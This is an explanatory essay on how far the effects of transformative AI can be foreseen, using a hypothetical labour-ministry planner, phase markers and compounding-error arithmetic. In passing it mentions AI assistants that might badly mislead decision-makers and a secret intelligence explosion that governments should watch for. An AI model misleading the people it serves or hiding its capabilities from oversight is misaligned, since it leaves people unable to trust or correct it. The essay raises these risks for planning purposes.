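# How far ahead the effects of a transformative technology can be anticipated

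## The claim and the terms it needs

A few technologies have changed nearly everything about how people live, and some writers on the long-term future expect artificial intelligence, or software copies of human brains, to do the same. Many of them divide such a period of change into phases. The early phase starts from a familiar world, so people can forecast some of it and plan for it. Later phases follow so much change that detailed plans made now will probably not fit them.

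Suppose a planner in a national labour ministry is asked in 2026 to prepare the country for the first five years in which AI systems do a large share of office work and research, and also for the four decades after that. For the first five years, she can work from what she knows about the present workforce, the firms that sell the systems, the rules on unemployment benefit, and the time it takes to open a training college. For the four decades, she would need to know whether most people still live on wages, who governs, and whether a labour ministry still exists. The answers depend on how the first five years go, and partly on what she does in them. She could make the second plan look as detailed as the first, but she would be making most of it up.

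### The terms

A transformative technology is one whose effects on society are comparable in size to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI this way in 2016. But in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found writers applying the word to anything from the effects of AI already visible at the time to a change in the basic conditions of human life. They proposed reserving "transformative" for technologies on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and calling those on the scale Karnofsky described "radically transformative".

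The larger kind makes foresight difficult, and their analysis helps to explain why. It separates how many areas of life a change reaches, how basic those areas are, and how much happens in a short time. Nuclear weapons changed war between great powers suddenly and fundamentally, but they reached far fewer areas of life than steam or electricity did. Barring an actual war, someone planning for a school system in 1946 could leave the bomb out of most of her forecasts. Breadth probably makes planning hardest, because people usually forecast one part of society by assuming the other parts will stay the same.

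Electricity and nuclear weapons therefore fall below this threshold. They are still useful evidence, because there are only two clear historical cases above it, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that both began with one or a few technologies on the smaller scale: domesticated plants for the agricultural revolution and steam power for the industrial one.

The transition is the period from the technology's first large effects, rather than its invention, until society has settled into a new condition. The research group Convergence Analysis separates the date on which developers produce transformative AI from the date on which it transforms society, because organisations must first build the systems into products, adopt them and change how they work. The gap can be long. In a division of industrial history that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce, Robert Ayres dates the change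 from water power to coal and steam to 1770 to 1800, and the application of steam to textiles and railways to 1825 to 1850.

The end of a transition is harder to identify. Sometimes society settles because of lock-in, where a state of affairs has become extremely hard to reverse. A harmless example is the QWERTY keyboard layout, which was patented for typewriters in 1878 and is still used on most computers.

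The early phase of the transition begins in a world much like today's and ends at a stated marker, and the later phases are everything after that. The marker is an event or a level of capability, such as AI systems doing most AI research. A calendar date wouldn't work, because nobody knows how much will have happened by a given date.

The last term is the foresight horizon, the amount of change beyond which forecasts are too unreliable to guide particular decisions. Beyond it, a planner may still be right that a country will want reserves of money and skill, but have no idea which college to build. The horizon also differs between quantities. Climate scientists can say with some confidence that the world will be warmer in thirty years, but no forecaster can say whether it will rain in Lisbon on a given afternoon next month. Using a single horizon is therefore a simplification, but a workable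 one for decisions that depend on many features of society at once.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea developed over some thirty years. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, held that people would have to discard their models of the world once greater-than-human minds were created. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord called people "nearsighted with respect to time" and concluded that specific work on a threat to humanity's survival loses much of its value if done long before the threat arrives. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with the sceptics in *The Age of Em* (2016), which used standard social and physical science to describe a society of ems, his word for software emulations of particular human brains. In 2022 Karnofsky proposed nearcasting, or answering strategic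 questions on the assumption that the technology arrives in a world otherwise like today's. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued that people can predict earlier transformations better than later ones and should find out which will come first. In 2026 Forethought researchers went further and proposed that strategists postpone most questions about the later phases until better-equipped people or AI systems can work on them.

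### Three claims in one

Put together, the view makes three claims:

1. Foresight fails with the amount of change, not with calendar time.
2. The early phase is close enough to today for people to forecast it in part.
3. What people cannot forecast, they can seldom plan for in detail.

Any of these can be false while the others are true, so it is worth taking them apart.

The claim about the amount of change is the least obvious of the three, since people normally state the range of a forecast in years, and Ord's own wording is about distance in time. The two measures agree while change runs at a steady pace, but they diverge when the pace shifts. In his talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Extending the pattern, he suggests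 that an economy after the next such transition might double every month. Twelve doublings multiply an economy about four thousand times. That takes three million years at the foragers' rate, 12,000 at the farmers' rate, 180 at the industrial rate, and one year at Hanson's projected rate. The size of the economy is a crude measure of how different a society has become, and the monthly figure is extrapolated from very few eras. But if that figure is roughly right, a one-year plan made in that economy would have to cover as much growth as a 180-year plan made today.

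In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue for a less extreme version, in which AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If they are right, the labour planner's "first five years" might run well past her foresight horizon, even though five years is an ordinary planning period for a ministry.

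A serious rival view is that much forecast failure comes from accidents, such as an assassination, an epidemic, or a close election. These accumulate over time whether or not a technology is transforming society. Weather forecasts, for example, fail within weeks even when the world has hardly changed. If accidents cause most failures, a slow transition would be no easier to foresee forty years ahead than a fast one, and it would be wrong to emphasize the amount of change. Both accidents and technological change probably contribute, in which case the claim should be that change shortens the range of foresight, without implying that the passage of time alone has no effect.

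How much of the early phase people can forecast depends partly on what that phase looks like, and Forethought's own scenarios pose some difficulty here. In one, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. The world then faces superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work) with today's institutions largely intact. A planner in this scenario could describe conditions well up to the breakthrough, but she would have almost no early phase to plan for because nearly all the change would come afterward.

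In another scenario, AI first speeds up the whole economy. Fortunes grow, many people lose their jobs, and different groups may hold power by the time an intelligence explosion begins. In a third scenario, AI first changes how people find information and coordinate, so later decision-makers might understand their situation far better than anyone does now, or be badly misled by their AI assistants.

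These paths call for different work. Forethought suggests preparing to automate safety research if the breakthrough comes out of a quiet world, building legal frameworks for AI agents if the economy accelerates first, and finding ways to measure which AI tools deserve trust if information and coordination change first. So a planner who knows today's world thoroughly still needs to know which path she is on. Forethought thinks the quiet path gets too much attention, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and present systems already look close to the kind that could drive big changes, but it doesn't call a focus on that path clearly wrong. The second claim therefore depends heavily on the words "in part", and it is only as good as the list of things they cover.

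People who accept that a horizon exists can still disagree about where it lies. Vinge put it at the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Hanson puts it a whole era later, at the end of the age of brain emulations, or "ems". He thinks people can "dimly" foresee the social effects of disruptive technologies, and his book covers em wages, cities, law and romance. But in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview by a research initiative on the digital economy, he said that the em era might last only a year or two, "after which something else may happen, I know not what." His blog post *A Post-Em-Era Hint* offers two guesses at an innovation that could start the next era: a better language for expressing brain states, and better markets for pooling beliefs. He calls them crude speculations, drawn from a pattern with three data points. Hanson is the writer most confident about seeing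 far, and the contrast between these two guesses and his hundreds of details about the em era is about as clear a picture of a foresight horizon as the literature offers.

### Forecasting a technology, forecasting its effects, and planning

Forecasting that a technology will exist, forecasting its effects on society, and planning each need different evidence, but people often treat them as the same activity.

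Vinge's paper discusses both when greater-than-human intelligence will arrive and what will follow, but a measured trend supports only the date. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. For what would happen a month or two after its arrival, he had "only analogies", chiefly the rise of humankind. Hanson instead assumes that cheap ems exist and reasons about the society that follows, while leaving the date as loose as "sometime in the next century or so". Someone could therefore accept nearly all of Hanson's analysis and still doubt that anyone will ever build an em. Similarly, someone who accepted Vinge's date would learn nothing from it about wages.

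Planning is also different, because it produces a decision. Stein-Perlman (2023), writing for the research project AI Impacts, says a plan describes what the relevant actors should do, and judges it by how much trying to carry it out improves important decisions. By that standard, a plan can succeed when a forecast fails, and vice versa.

Suppose the labour planner can buy her country's workers a form of insurance that costs one unit and pays ten if machines drive wages down to almost nothing. Counting only money, it is worth buying if the chance of that collapse is above one in ten. One adviser puts the chance at 20% and another at 90%. The insurance is worth buying at either figure, so the planner doesn't need to decide which adviser is right. She doesn't need a date either. Hanson's advice for an em transition has the same form. He expects that the transition will not come soon but could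 finish within five years of starting, so he recommends making sure beforehand that everyone has assets or insurance to live on, and then waiting.

Such a plan still depends on some beliefs about the future. Courts must still enforce the contract, and the insurer must survive the event, which it won't if its wealth consists of loans to the workers who have just lost their incomes. Assets would protect their owners in Hanson's scenario, where humans as a group own enough to grow rich while their wages vanish, but not in a scenario where property rights collapse. Like much good planning, this approach replaces a hard forecast (when the event will happen, and which machine will cause it) with an easier one (that ownership will still count for something).

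Suppose the adviser who said 90% is right about the wages, and the planner must now choose among three retraining schemes: nursing, electrical work and the supervision of AI systems. The forecast doesn't help her choose, because she needs to know which kinds of work will keep their value longest, and a single probability of a general collapse is compatible with any of the three being best. The essay *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* describes the same problem in practice. It discusses forecasts on important questions about AI by people with excellent records of accuracy, including a set commissioned for a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities. That paper gave readers a few points of disagreement but no complete argument or model behind the numbers. Without the reasons for a forecast, a planner can't tell what she might change to affect the outcome, and can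 do little except decide how worried to be.

What Stein-Perlman calls a playbook falls between a single detailed plan and no plan at all. It is roughly a rule that matches observations about the state of the world to plans. The labour planner might write one scheme for the case where clerical jobs disappear first and another for the case where research speeds up and employment holds, and decide in advance which statistics she would use to choose between them. She then doesn't need to predict which case will occur, but she does have to think of the cases and recognise them in time, and both get harder as the world moves away from the one she knows. The third claim is qualified with "seldom" and "in detail" to allow for insurance, reserves and playbooks, and it mainly rules out the forty-year blueprint. It also doesn't justify ignoring the later decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people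 cannot always delegate the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems, and where they are right, a planner may have to prepare for a decision whose circumstances she cannot describe.

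## Dividing the onset of a technology into phases

The labour planner has to decide where her first plan ends. Her finance ministry would like it to end in a set year, because that makes budgeting easier. But forecasts of what will have happened by a given year keep changing, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060. A year later the median was 2047. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A ministry that had used the 2020 forecast to date the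 end of its early phase would have had to bring that date forward by about 37 years by early 2026.

The definition of an observable marker doesn't change when forecasts do. "AI systems do more than half of AI research" describes the same conditions whether that happens in 2028 or 2060, so a plan that runs until then will at least end in the conditions its author had in mind. Sarma and colleagues suggest this event, along with AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, as a point when planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off.

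The markers that matter most for dividing the onset into phases are often hard to observe, so a planner has to choose between them and markers that are easier to check. For example, the best evidence of how much AI research is done by AI systems is in the internal records of the companies that build them, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts. The amount of computing power used to train a system is easier to check, and some frameworks use it as a threshold. But the same amount can produce systems of very different ability, and a developer who wants to avoid the rules can stay just under the threshold.

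### Three ways to draw the boundary

Sarma and colleagues divide the onset of a technology into three phases, according to how far it has spread. A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people widely use products with that capability. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

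The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that future gaps will be as long, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and very capable AI might help with its own deployment.

Phases also let a government match policies to stages. A system that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern once it exists, whether or not anyone sells it, so security policy should respond to capability. Labour policy can respond to measured effects on jobs and wages, which come later. A government that took this approach would use several phase boundaries at once.

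The Forethought researchers who proposed in 2026 that strategists postpone most later questions use a single boundary, suited to their own work. Their early period ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research (figuring out what to do about AI) reaches 100 times today's level. The delay gives the new capacity time to produce something. They guess that this will be in about five years, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15. They then suggest looking ahead through a middle period, which lasts until the world economy has grown about a hundredfold. Most of what happens after that is probably beyond the foresight horizon.

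Hundredfold growth takes between six and seven doublings, which is about a century at the industrial era's rate and less than seven months at the rate Hanson projects for the next era. The middle period therefore covers a fixed amount of change, but its length depends on the growth rate. Defining it this way makes sense if foresight fails because of how much has changed rather than how much time has passed.

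Strategic research is hard to measure. No statistical office tracks it, and it isn't clear whether a hundredfold increase means a hundred times as many memos or a hundred times as much understanding. People could easily disagree for years about whether the world had passed this marker. The marker still suits Forethought's purpose, because a strategist has good reason to leave a question for later only if much better help is coming.

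Hanson divides history by the growth rate of the economy. In Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted curves to estimates of world production over two million years and found that three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry) described them well. To allow for sharp or gradual changes from one mode to the next, he combined the output of an old mode, x, and a new mode, y, with the formula

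C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. When a is very large, the economy switches almost at once to whichever mode is bigger, and when a is close to zero, the change is very slow. Hanson estimated a to be 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry.

Under this formula, the growth rate of the whole economy is a weighted average of the two modes' rates. With Hanson's estimates, the weight on the new mode goes from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years for farming and about 430 years for industry. The transition to industry took fewer years, but it was far more gradual relative to how fast the new mode grows. At its own growth rate, the farming economy could have doubled fewer than three times during its transition, and the industrial economy nearly seventy times.

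A boundary in the middle of a 430-year transition is hard to place. If the boundary is the date when the new mode overtakes the old, this model starts the industrial era in 2020. A second model in the same paper, which adds four modes together, starts it in 1903, after an intermediate mode that began to dominate in 1730. The two models fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. Everyone agrees that the transition took place, but the possible dates for it span 290 years, from 1730 to 2020.

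Hanson offers a way to notice a new era earlier. A new mode should already be growing at its own fast rate, in small quantities, well before it affects total production. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every fifteen years since around 1750, when world production took about a century to double. Someone watching the journals could have seen the pace of the industrial economy some 150 years before 1903. But this is much easier in hindsight because, as Hanson notes, many things grow faster than the economy for a while, and almost all of them slow down.

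### One timeline, five boundaries

Suppose AI develops as follows. In 2028 a company has a system in its laboratory that can do most office and research work. By early 2030 strategic research capacity has passed 100 times its 2026 level and has had a month or two to produce results. In 2032 most large employers use such systems. In 2035 the effects show clearly in wages and employment. In 2041 a largely automated sector, doubling every year, grows to more than half of world output, and by 2047 the world economy is 100 times its 2030 size.

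The planner's government must make five decisions and needs the result of each by a certain date. The table shows whether that date falls before or after each boundary.

| Decision and date needed | Capability exists (2028) | Strategic research ×100 (2030) | Deployment (2032) | Societal effects (2035) | New growth era (2041) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests for new AI systems (2027) | Before | Before | Before | Before | Before |
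| Liability for mistakes by AI at work (2031) | After | After | Before | Before | Before |
| Insurance for millions of displaced office workers (2034) | After | After | After | Before | Before |
| A tax to replace income tax on wages (2039) | After | After | After | After | Before |
| Division of resources in space (2050) | After | After | After | After | After |

If the early phase ends when the capability exists, it lasts two years and contains one decision. If it ends with the new growth era, it lasts fifteen years and contains four, but by then "a world much like today's" is a poor description of the planner's circumstances. Only the first and last decisions fall in the same phase whichever marker is used. A person who says that a government should "plan for the early phase" has therefore said little about unemployment insurance unless she specifies which marker ends that phase.

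The insurance scheme also shows why it is usually better to sort decisions by when work has to start than by when their results are needed. Suppose the scheme takes five years to set up. The ministry must then begin in 2029, before strategic research has reached Forethought's marker and six years before the labour statistics show anything clearly. Sarma and colleagues qualify their own scheme in the same way. They would let economic effects trigger the payments, but they point out that the funding, retraining capacity and benefit systems take years of legislative and administrative work.

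### Three paths through the early phase

The timeline puts the effects of AI in one order. The order varies across the three paths in Forethought's 2025 article, and this moves the boundaries between phases.

On the quiet path, where a sudden breakthrough sets off what Forethought calls a silent intelligence explosion, planners might prepare to automate safety research and also try to arrange a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. Preparation for most other changes could wait until superintelligent help is available. In the invented timeline, the events of 2028 and 2030 would fall within months of each other, and people would notice the early phase ending only shortly before it was over.

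On the "turbocharged economy" path, growth speeds up first, while research still needs humans, and society learns by trial and error how to handle increasingly capable AI systems. By the time an intelligence explosion begins, AI would be a much bigger political issue than it is now, and governments might be struggling to keep up with industry. So besides legal frameworks for AI agents, Forethought would work on keeping a healthy balance of power among people and keeping liberal governments relevant. Wages and power could shift before strategic research increases a hundredfold. Forethought's early period would then include many unfamiliar developments, and the planner couldn't assume that she knew all of them just because they were "early".

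On the "epistemics first" path, information and coordination change first. If this goes well, decision-makers could avoid many serious mistakes, and very large-scale deliberation might become feasible. Forethought therefore recommends laying the groundwork for plans that need ambitious coordination, and giving less attention to plans that depend on how institutions reason today. It also recommends more work on how this path could go wrong. The rise in strategic research could come while most people still have the same jobs, so the world might still look quite ordinary when the early period ends.

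Forethought also thinks people may be able to change the order. It regards the silent path as unusually dangerous and suggests speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools for coordination, so that they arrive first. If that is possible, the planner can partly choose where her boundary falls. But it would be hard to speed up some kinds of AI without speeding up the rest, and a policy meant to lengthen the early phase could shorten it.

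There is still a case for concentrating on the silent path, because few other people would be working on the problem in that world and its background is comparatively easy to predict. Forethought replies that, in practice, people today often aren't well placed to help in that scenario, and that some of the other paths also offer extra leverage.

### If progress jumps

Dividing a technology's onset into phases is most useful if small changes come before large ones. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, as summarised by Sarma and colleagues, argues that they will. He expects AI to speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with each improvement having visible effects before the next big one. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth of about 19% a year, around four times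 the industrial era's rate. But it would give the planner a few years in which the figures looked extraordinary and she could still act.

People who expect a rapid takeoff argue that once AI systems do most AI research, the feedback could compress years of progress into months or weeks, and that this could happen inside a laboratory before the economy had changed much. The two sides disagree less about smoothness than it seems. Progress might be smooth from day to day in the laboratory but look sudden to a ministry that receives employment figures every quarter. For a planner, any change that starts and finishes between two of her decisions is a jump. To see such a change coming, she needs markers from inside the companies.

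Some apparent jumps in AI ability depend on how the ability is scored. When researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, the sudden improvements became gradual. This counts against the idea that new abilities appear suddenly, and it suggests that someone with the right measurements could anticipate them. But steady growth in ability can still lead to sudden danger when only success matters, as with a weapon design, which does little harm if it only nearly works.

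Tom Davidson modelled AI takeoff and found that, under many sets of assumptions, the world changes substantially before AI fully matches humans. If so, there will be an early phase worth planning for. But the result depends heavily on how quickly AI can replace human researchers, which nobody knows, and no independent group has systematically replicated the model. A planner who sees even a one in five chance of a jump should complete some preparations beforehand, because a jump would leave no time to respond to a marker.

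### If the effects take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. They distinguish three phases, which are the invention of a method, the innovation that turns it into a product, and its diffusion through society. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the phases with a new language model (invention), a legal research tool built on it (innovation) and the mass adoption of that tool by law firms (diffusion). Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption, when individuals try the products, and adaptation, the slower change that follows. On this view, adaptation largely determines how quickly the transformative effects arrive.

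If the adaptation takes forty years, the upper end of the range for electric factories, a planner who starts work at 25 in 2026 will be 65 when it finishes. Nearly all her career decisions would fall in the early phase, so knowing the phase wouldn't help her make them. Dividing by industry would be more useful, since AI might change law firms in ten years and building sites in thirty.

A slow early phase might also be hard to foresee. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later explanation of the essay, says that the societal effects of AI are unpredictable even over three to five years and with existing capabilities. If that is correct, slow change gives planners more time to react but not much better forecasts.

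AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists, and argues that people should prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. The same group produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Present adoption can't settle how fast advanced AI would spread, because fast sign-ups for a chatbot don't show that firms have reorganised around it, and slow reorganisation around today's systems may reveal little about systems that could do the reorganising themselves.

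At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with some of the *AI 2027* team. The article, published in the magazine Asterisk, sets out eleven points of agreement.

Five of the claims are predictions. AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans do, but faster and more cheaply. Strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing tests. In 2029 it may still fail at mundane tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then. AI will be at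 least as important as the internet.

The other six are mostly about policy. Nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, so society needs other defences as well. AI systems should not control critical systems or make important decisions on their own. Developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits, and governments should build the expertise to follow the industry. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, so governments should watch for one.

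This agreement somewhat supports the idea of an early phase. People with very different pictures of 2040 described 2028 similarly and could recommend many of the same measures, though both camps may be wrong about 2028. They also wrote that saying more about AI's effects would be as hard as predicting in 1990 how the internet would transform society.

Both camps in effect accept strong AGI as the boundary, but they would look for it in different places. *AI 2027* presents it as the result of continuous, accelerating progress in AI research, and in November 2025 the team's median dates for it ran from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI is a property of a system together with its environment, and that developers can't build it in a laboratory without feedback from the real world. If it comes gradually, they think it lies further ahead than people can reasonably foresee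 and plan for. The *AI 2027* camp adds that AI may stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, particularly if it can do many jobs long before it can do nearly all of them. The two camps could therefore agree on the definition and still disagree, in some future year, about whether strong AGI had arrived.

### Signs of a badly drawn boundary

A marker needs more specific wording if two well-informed people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it has been reached. "AGI" alone is a poor marker for this reason. "AI systems complete multiweek software projects without help" is better, although someone still has to say which projects and how often.

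A boundary is also suspect if people can find it only in hindsight, like Hanson's start of the industrial era, or if the organisation it is meant to restrain can decide when to cross it, as with a limit on computing power. A boundary may also come too late to be useful. Clear evidence of mass unemployment is a sensible point to start paying benefits, but the benefits need to be designed well before then.

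If nearly all of the planner's decisions fall on one side of the boundary, it isn't helping her sort them, and she should try another or use different boundaries for different kinds of decision. If she can't name anything she would do differently the day after the marker, she probably chose the marker because it sounded important.

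## Why later phases are harder to predict

Wherever the planner draws her boundary, she will probably predict what comes after it less accurately than what comes before. Some of the reasons are arithmetical, such as the way small errors multiply. Others are hard to quantify, such as the appearance of institutions that nobody has imagined yet. However, a few features of the distant future may be easier to predict than the events that lead to them.

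### How errors build up

Suppose the planner wants to know whether taxes on wages will still pay for her country's pensions in 2045. She reasons that AI systems will learn to do most office work, firms will buy them, the firms will cut staff rather than produce more, the displaced workers won't find jobs at similar pay, and so on until the pension fund runs short. If the argument takes three steps and she gives each an 80% chance, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8³, or 51%. If it takes ten steps, the chance is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the argument will probably fail somewhere even though each step is likely.

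This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but being right about the earlier ones often changes her chance of being right about the next. If the main danger is that she has misjudged how capable AI will become, getting the first step right makes her more likely to be right about all the others. With an 80% chance for the first step and 95% for each of the nine after it, her chance of getting all ten right is 50%. Her chance of being right can also fall at each step, because each takes place in a world less like the one she knows. If it starts at 80% and drops by five percentage points at every step, her chance of getting all ten right is about 0.3%.

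The 11% is also only the chance that pensions run short through this particular sequence of events. They could run short without AI, because people have fewer children.

A forecaster who correctly predicts what kinds of changes will occur can still badly misjudge their size. If two economies start out equal and one grows at 10% a year and the other at 30%, the faster one is 1.65 times as large after three years. A finance ministry could probably cope with an error of that size. After twenty years, the slower economy has grown about sevenfold and the faster one 190-fold, a 28-fold difference. The more familiar disagreement, between 2% and 4% growth, leads to only a 1.5-fold difference over the same period. Compounding therefore makes long-range forecasts unreliable mainly when forecasters don't know which of several very different growth rates will apply.

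A mistake about the underlying growth rate also pushes the forecast in the same direction every year, so the errors don't cancel. If growth were instead 10% or 30% each year, decided by a coin toss, good and bad years would partly cancel. Over twenty years, there would be about a three-in-four chance of getting between eight and twelve fast years, and the largest final size in that range would be only about twice the smallest.

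The planner can avoid some of this difficulty by planning for an amount of growth instead of a date, as Forethought does with its marker of hundredfold growth, but her pensioners' ages will still depend on the date.

Better forecasters may help less than one would hope. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a paper on how quickly AI could become superhuman, discusses an argument that exact simulation gets exponentially more complex, so forecasters must simplify, and the resulting errors accumulate until they overwhelm the prediction. If so, extra intelligence would add little foresight past a certain point. Hanson doubts that AI systems will be much better at predicting their own future than people are today. They might be if the world stayed the same while they improved, but smarter AI will also make the world more complex. Later forecasters would still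 have the clear advantage of being closer to the events.

### A century in ten years

At ten times the usual pace, twenty years of change happen in two years. If a planner can normally predict twenty years ahead, and how far ahead she can predict depends only on how much changes, she can now predict only two years ahead.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In their scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts around seven months. Thirty newly independent states form within a year, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929.

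MacAskill and Moorhouse use the example to show how hard it would be to make good decisions, but it applies equally to forecasting. A five-year plan written in January 1925 would have to cover everything up to 1975. Even a six-month plan would have to allow for the Wall Street crash, which would fall in June.

Faster change makes forecasting harder because people don't speed up along with their technology. If everything sped up equally, forecasters would think ten times faster too, and the acceleration wouldn't matter much. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the real century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also run on fixed schedules. During the COVID pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key vaccine meeting almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice. At ten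 times the usual pace, those 15 days would contain five months of change. A training college that takes five years to open would admit its first students after 50 years' worth of change.

The planner would also get fewer chances to correct herself. If her statistical office surveys employers once a year and ten years' change happens in one, she would see one survey during that change instead of ten.

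She couldn't avoid the problem by compressing a familiar stretch of history, because a faster history would have gone differently. In the compressed century, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

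The acceleration would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less. Many rules of thumb about how long one development takes to follow another would no longer hold. But whatever doesn't accelerate remains a fairly good basis for forecasts. For example, the planner can count nearly everyone who will turn 18 in her country in 2040, because they are already alive.

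The tenfold pace is itself a forecast, and many people reject it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that society adopts new technology slowly, laboratories could make a century's worth of discoveries while the labour market changed at roughly its usual speed. Planners would then be unable to predict as far ahead in science as they can now, but could still predict employment about as far ahead.

### Problems that don't fit into the arithmetic

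All these calculations assume that the forecaster can list the possibilities. A forecaster in 1925 couldn't have done that for 2025, even at the normal pace of progress. She had no theory of computation, no game theory and no knowledge of the structure of DNA. She couldn't have estimated the chance of a software fault grounding an airline's planes, because she wouldn't have understood the question. She could have correctly predicted that some unknown machine would probably cause trouble someday, but that would have been too vague to be of much use.

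New actors cause a similar problem. People often forecast politics by asking what each main actor wants, which works only if they know who the actors will be. The United Nations, NATO, the International Monetary Fund and dozens of new states all emerged in the century after 1925. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to introduce AI agents, and perhaps digital beings with moral claims of their own.

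Hanson considers this one of the harder parts of thinking about the future. He told David Wright in the podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens* that humans have spent the past 100,000 years finding new ways to coordinate minds like ours, while the minds hardly changed at a basic level. Our descendants may change them, and the range of possible minds is enormous. Social scientists' findings about how people behave in groups may therefore be of little use in predicting how those minds would behave.

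Some facts about the future can't be known yet because they depend on decisions people haven't made. If the state of the world in 2045 depends on ten decisions with two options each, there are 1,024 possible combinations of choices. The planner will make some of those decisions herself, which makes the future harder for her to forecast but lets her influence it. Even Vinge, who thought superhuman intelligence was inevitable if it was possible, held that people could influence how it began. He compared it to starting an avalanche, where a small nudge can matter a great deal, although it may not be clear which nudge is right.

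Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose the country will be short of 10,000 nurses in 2032 if no forecast is published, and that for every two vacancies the ministry announces, one extra person trains as a nurse. If the ministry announces a shortage of 10,000, another 5,000 people train and the actual shortage is only half the forecast. If it announces a shortage of 6,667, about 3,333 people train and the forecast comes true. But to find that number, the ministry has to know how strongly people respond to its announcements. It can estimate this from past announcements as long as people keep choosing careers in roughly the way they do now, but it has no such record for a labour market made up mostly of AI systems.

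The same loss of precedent affects forecasting more generally. A planner whose town loses its largest factory can look up what happened in fifty other towns, but there are only two earlier cases of the whole economy moving to a new way of growing. In the interview with Wright, Hanson says that the industrial revolution would have been pretty hard to anticipate a thousand years beforehand, and that this should make people cautious about how far they can see now. He also acknowledges that his own forecasts about ems depend on society not changing too much before ems arrive. If some other kind of AI transforms the economy first, ems would arrive in a later phase, and much of what he assumes about the starting conditions would no longer hold.

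### Vinge's wall

So far, foresight has worsened gradually. In his 1993 paper, Vinge argued for a more abrupt decline. He wrote that animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can simulate the results of their actions in their heads. He argued that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would produce a world as different from our past as humans are from the lower animals. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because their job was to work out in detail what technology would do. He wrote that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was getting closer.

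Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a human one but runs much faster, while a "strongly superhuman" mind differs in kind. To explain the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Strongly superhuman minds might exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and might copy and merge parts of themselves. Most ordinary explanations of behaviour start from a particular person who wants a particular thing, so they would be hard to apply to such minds.

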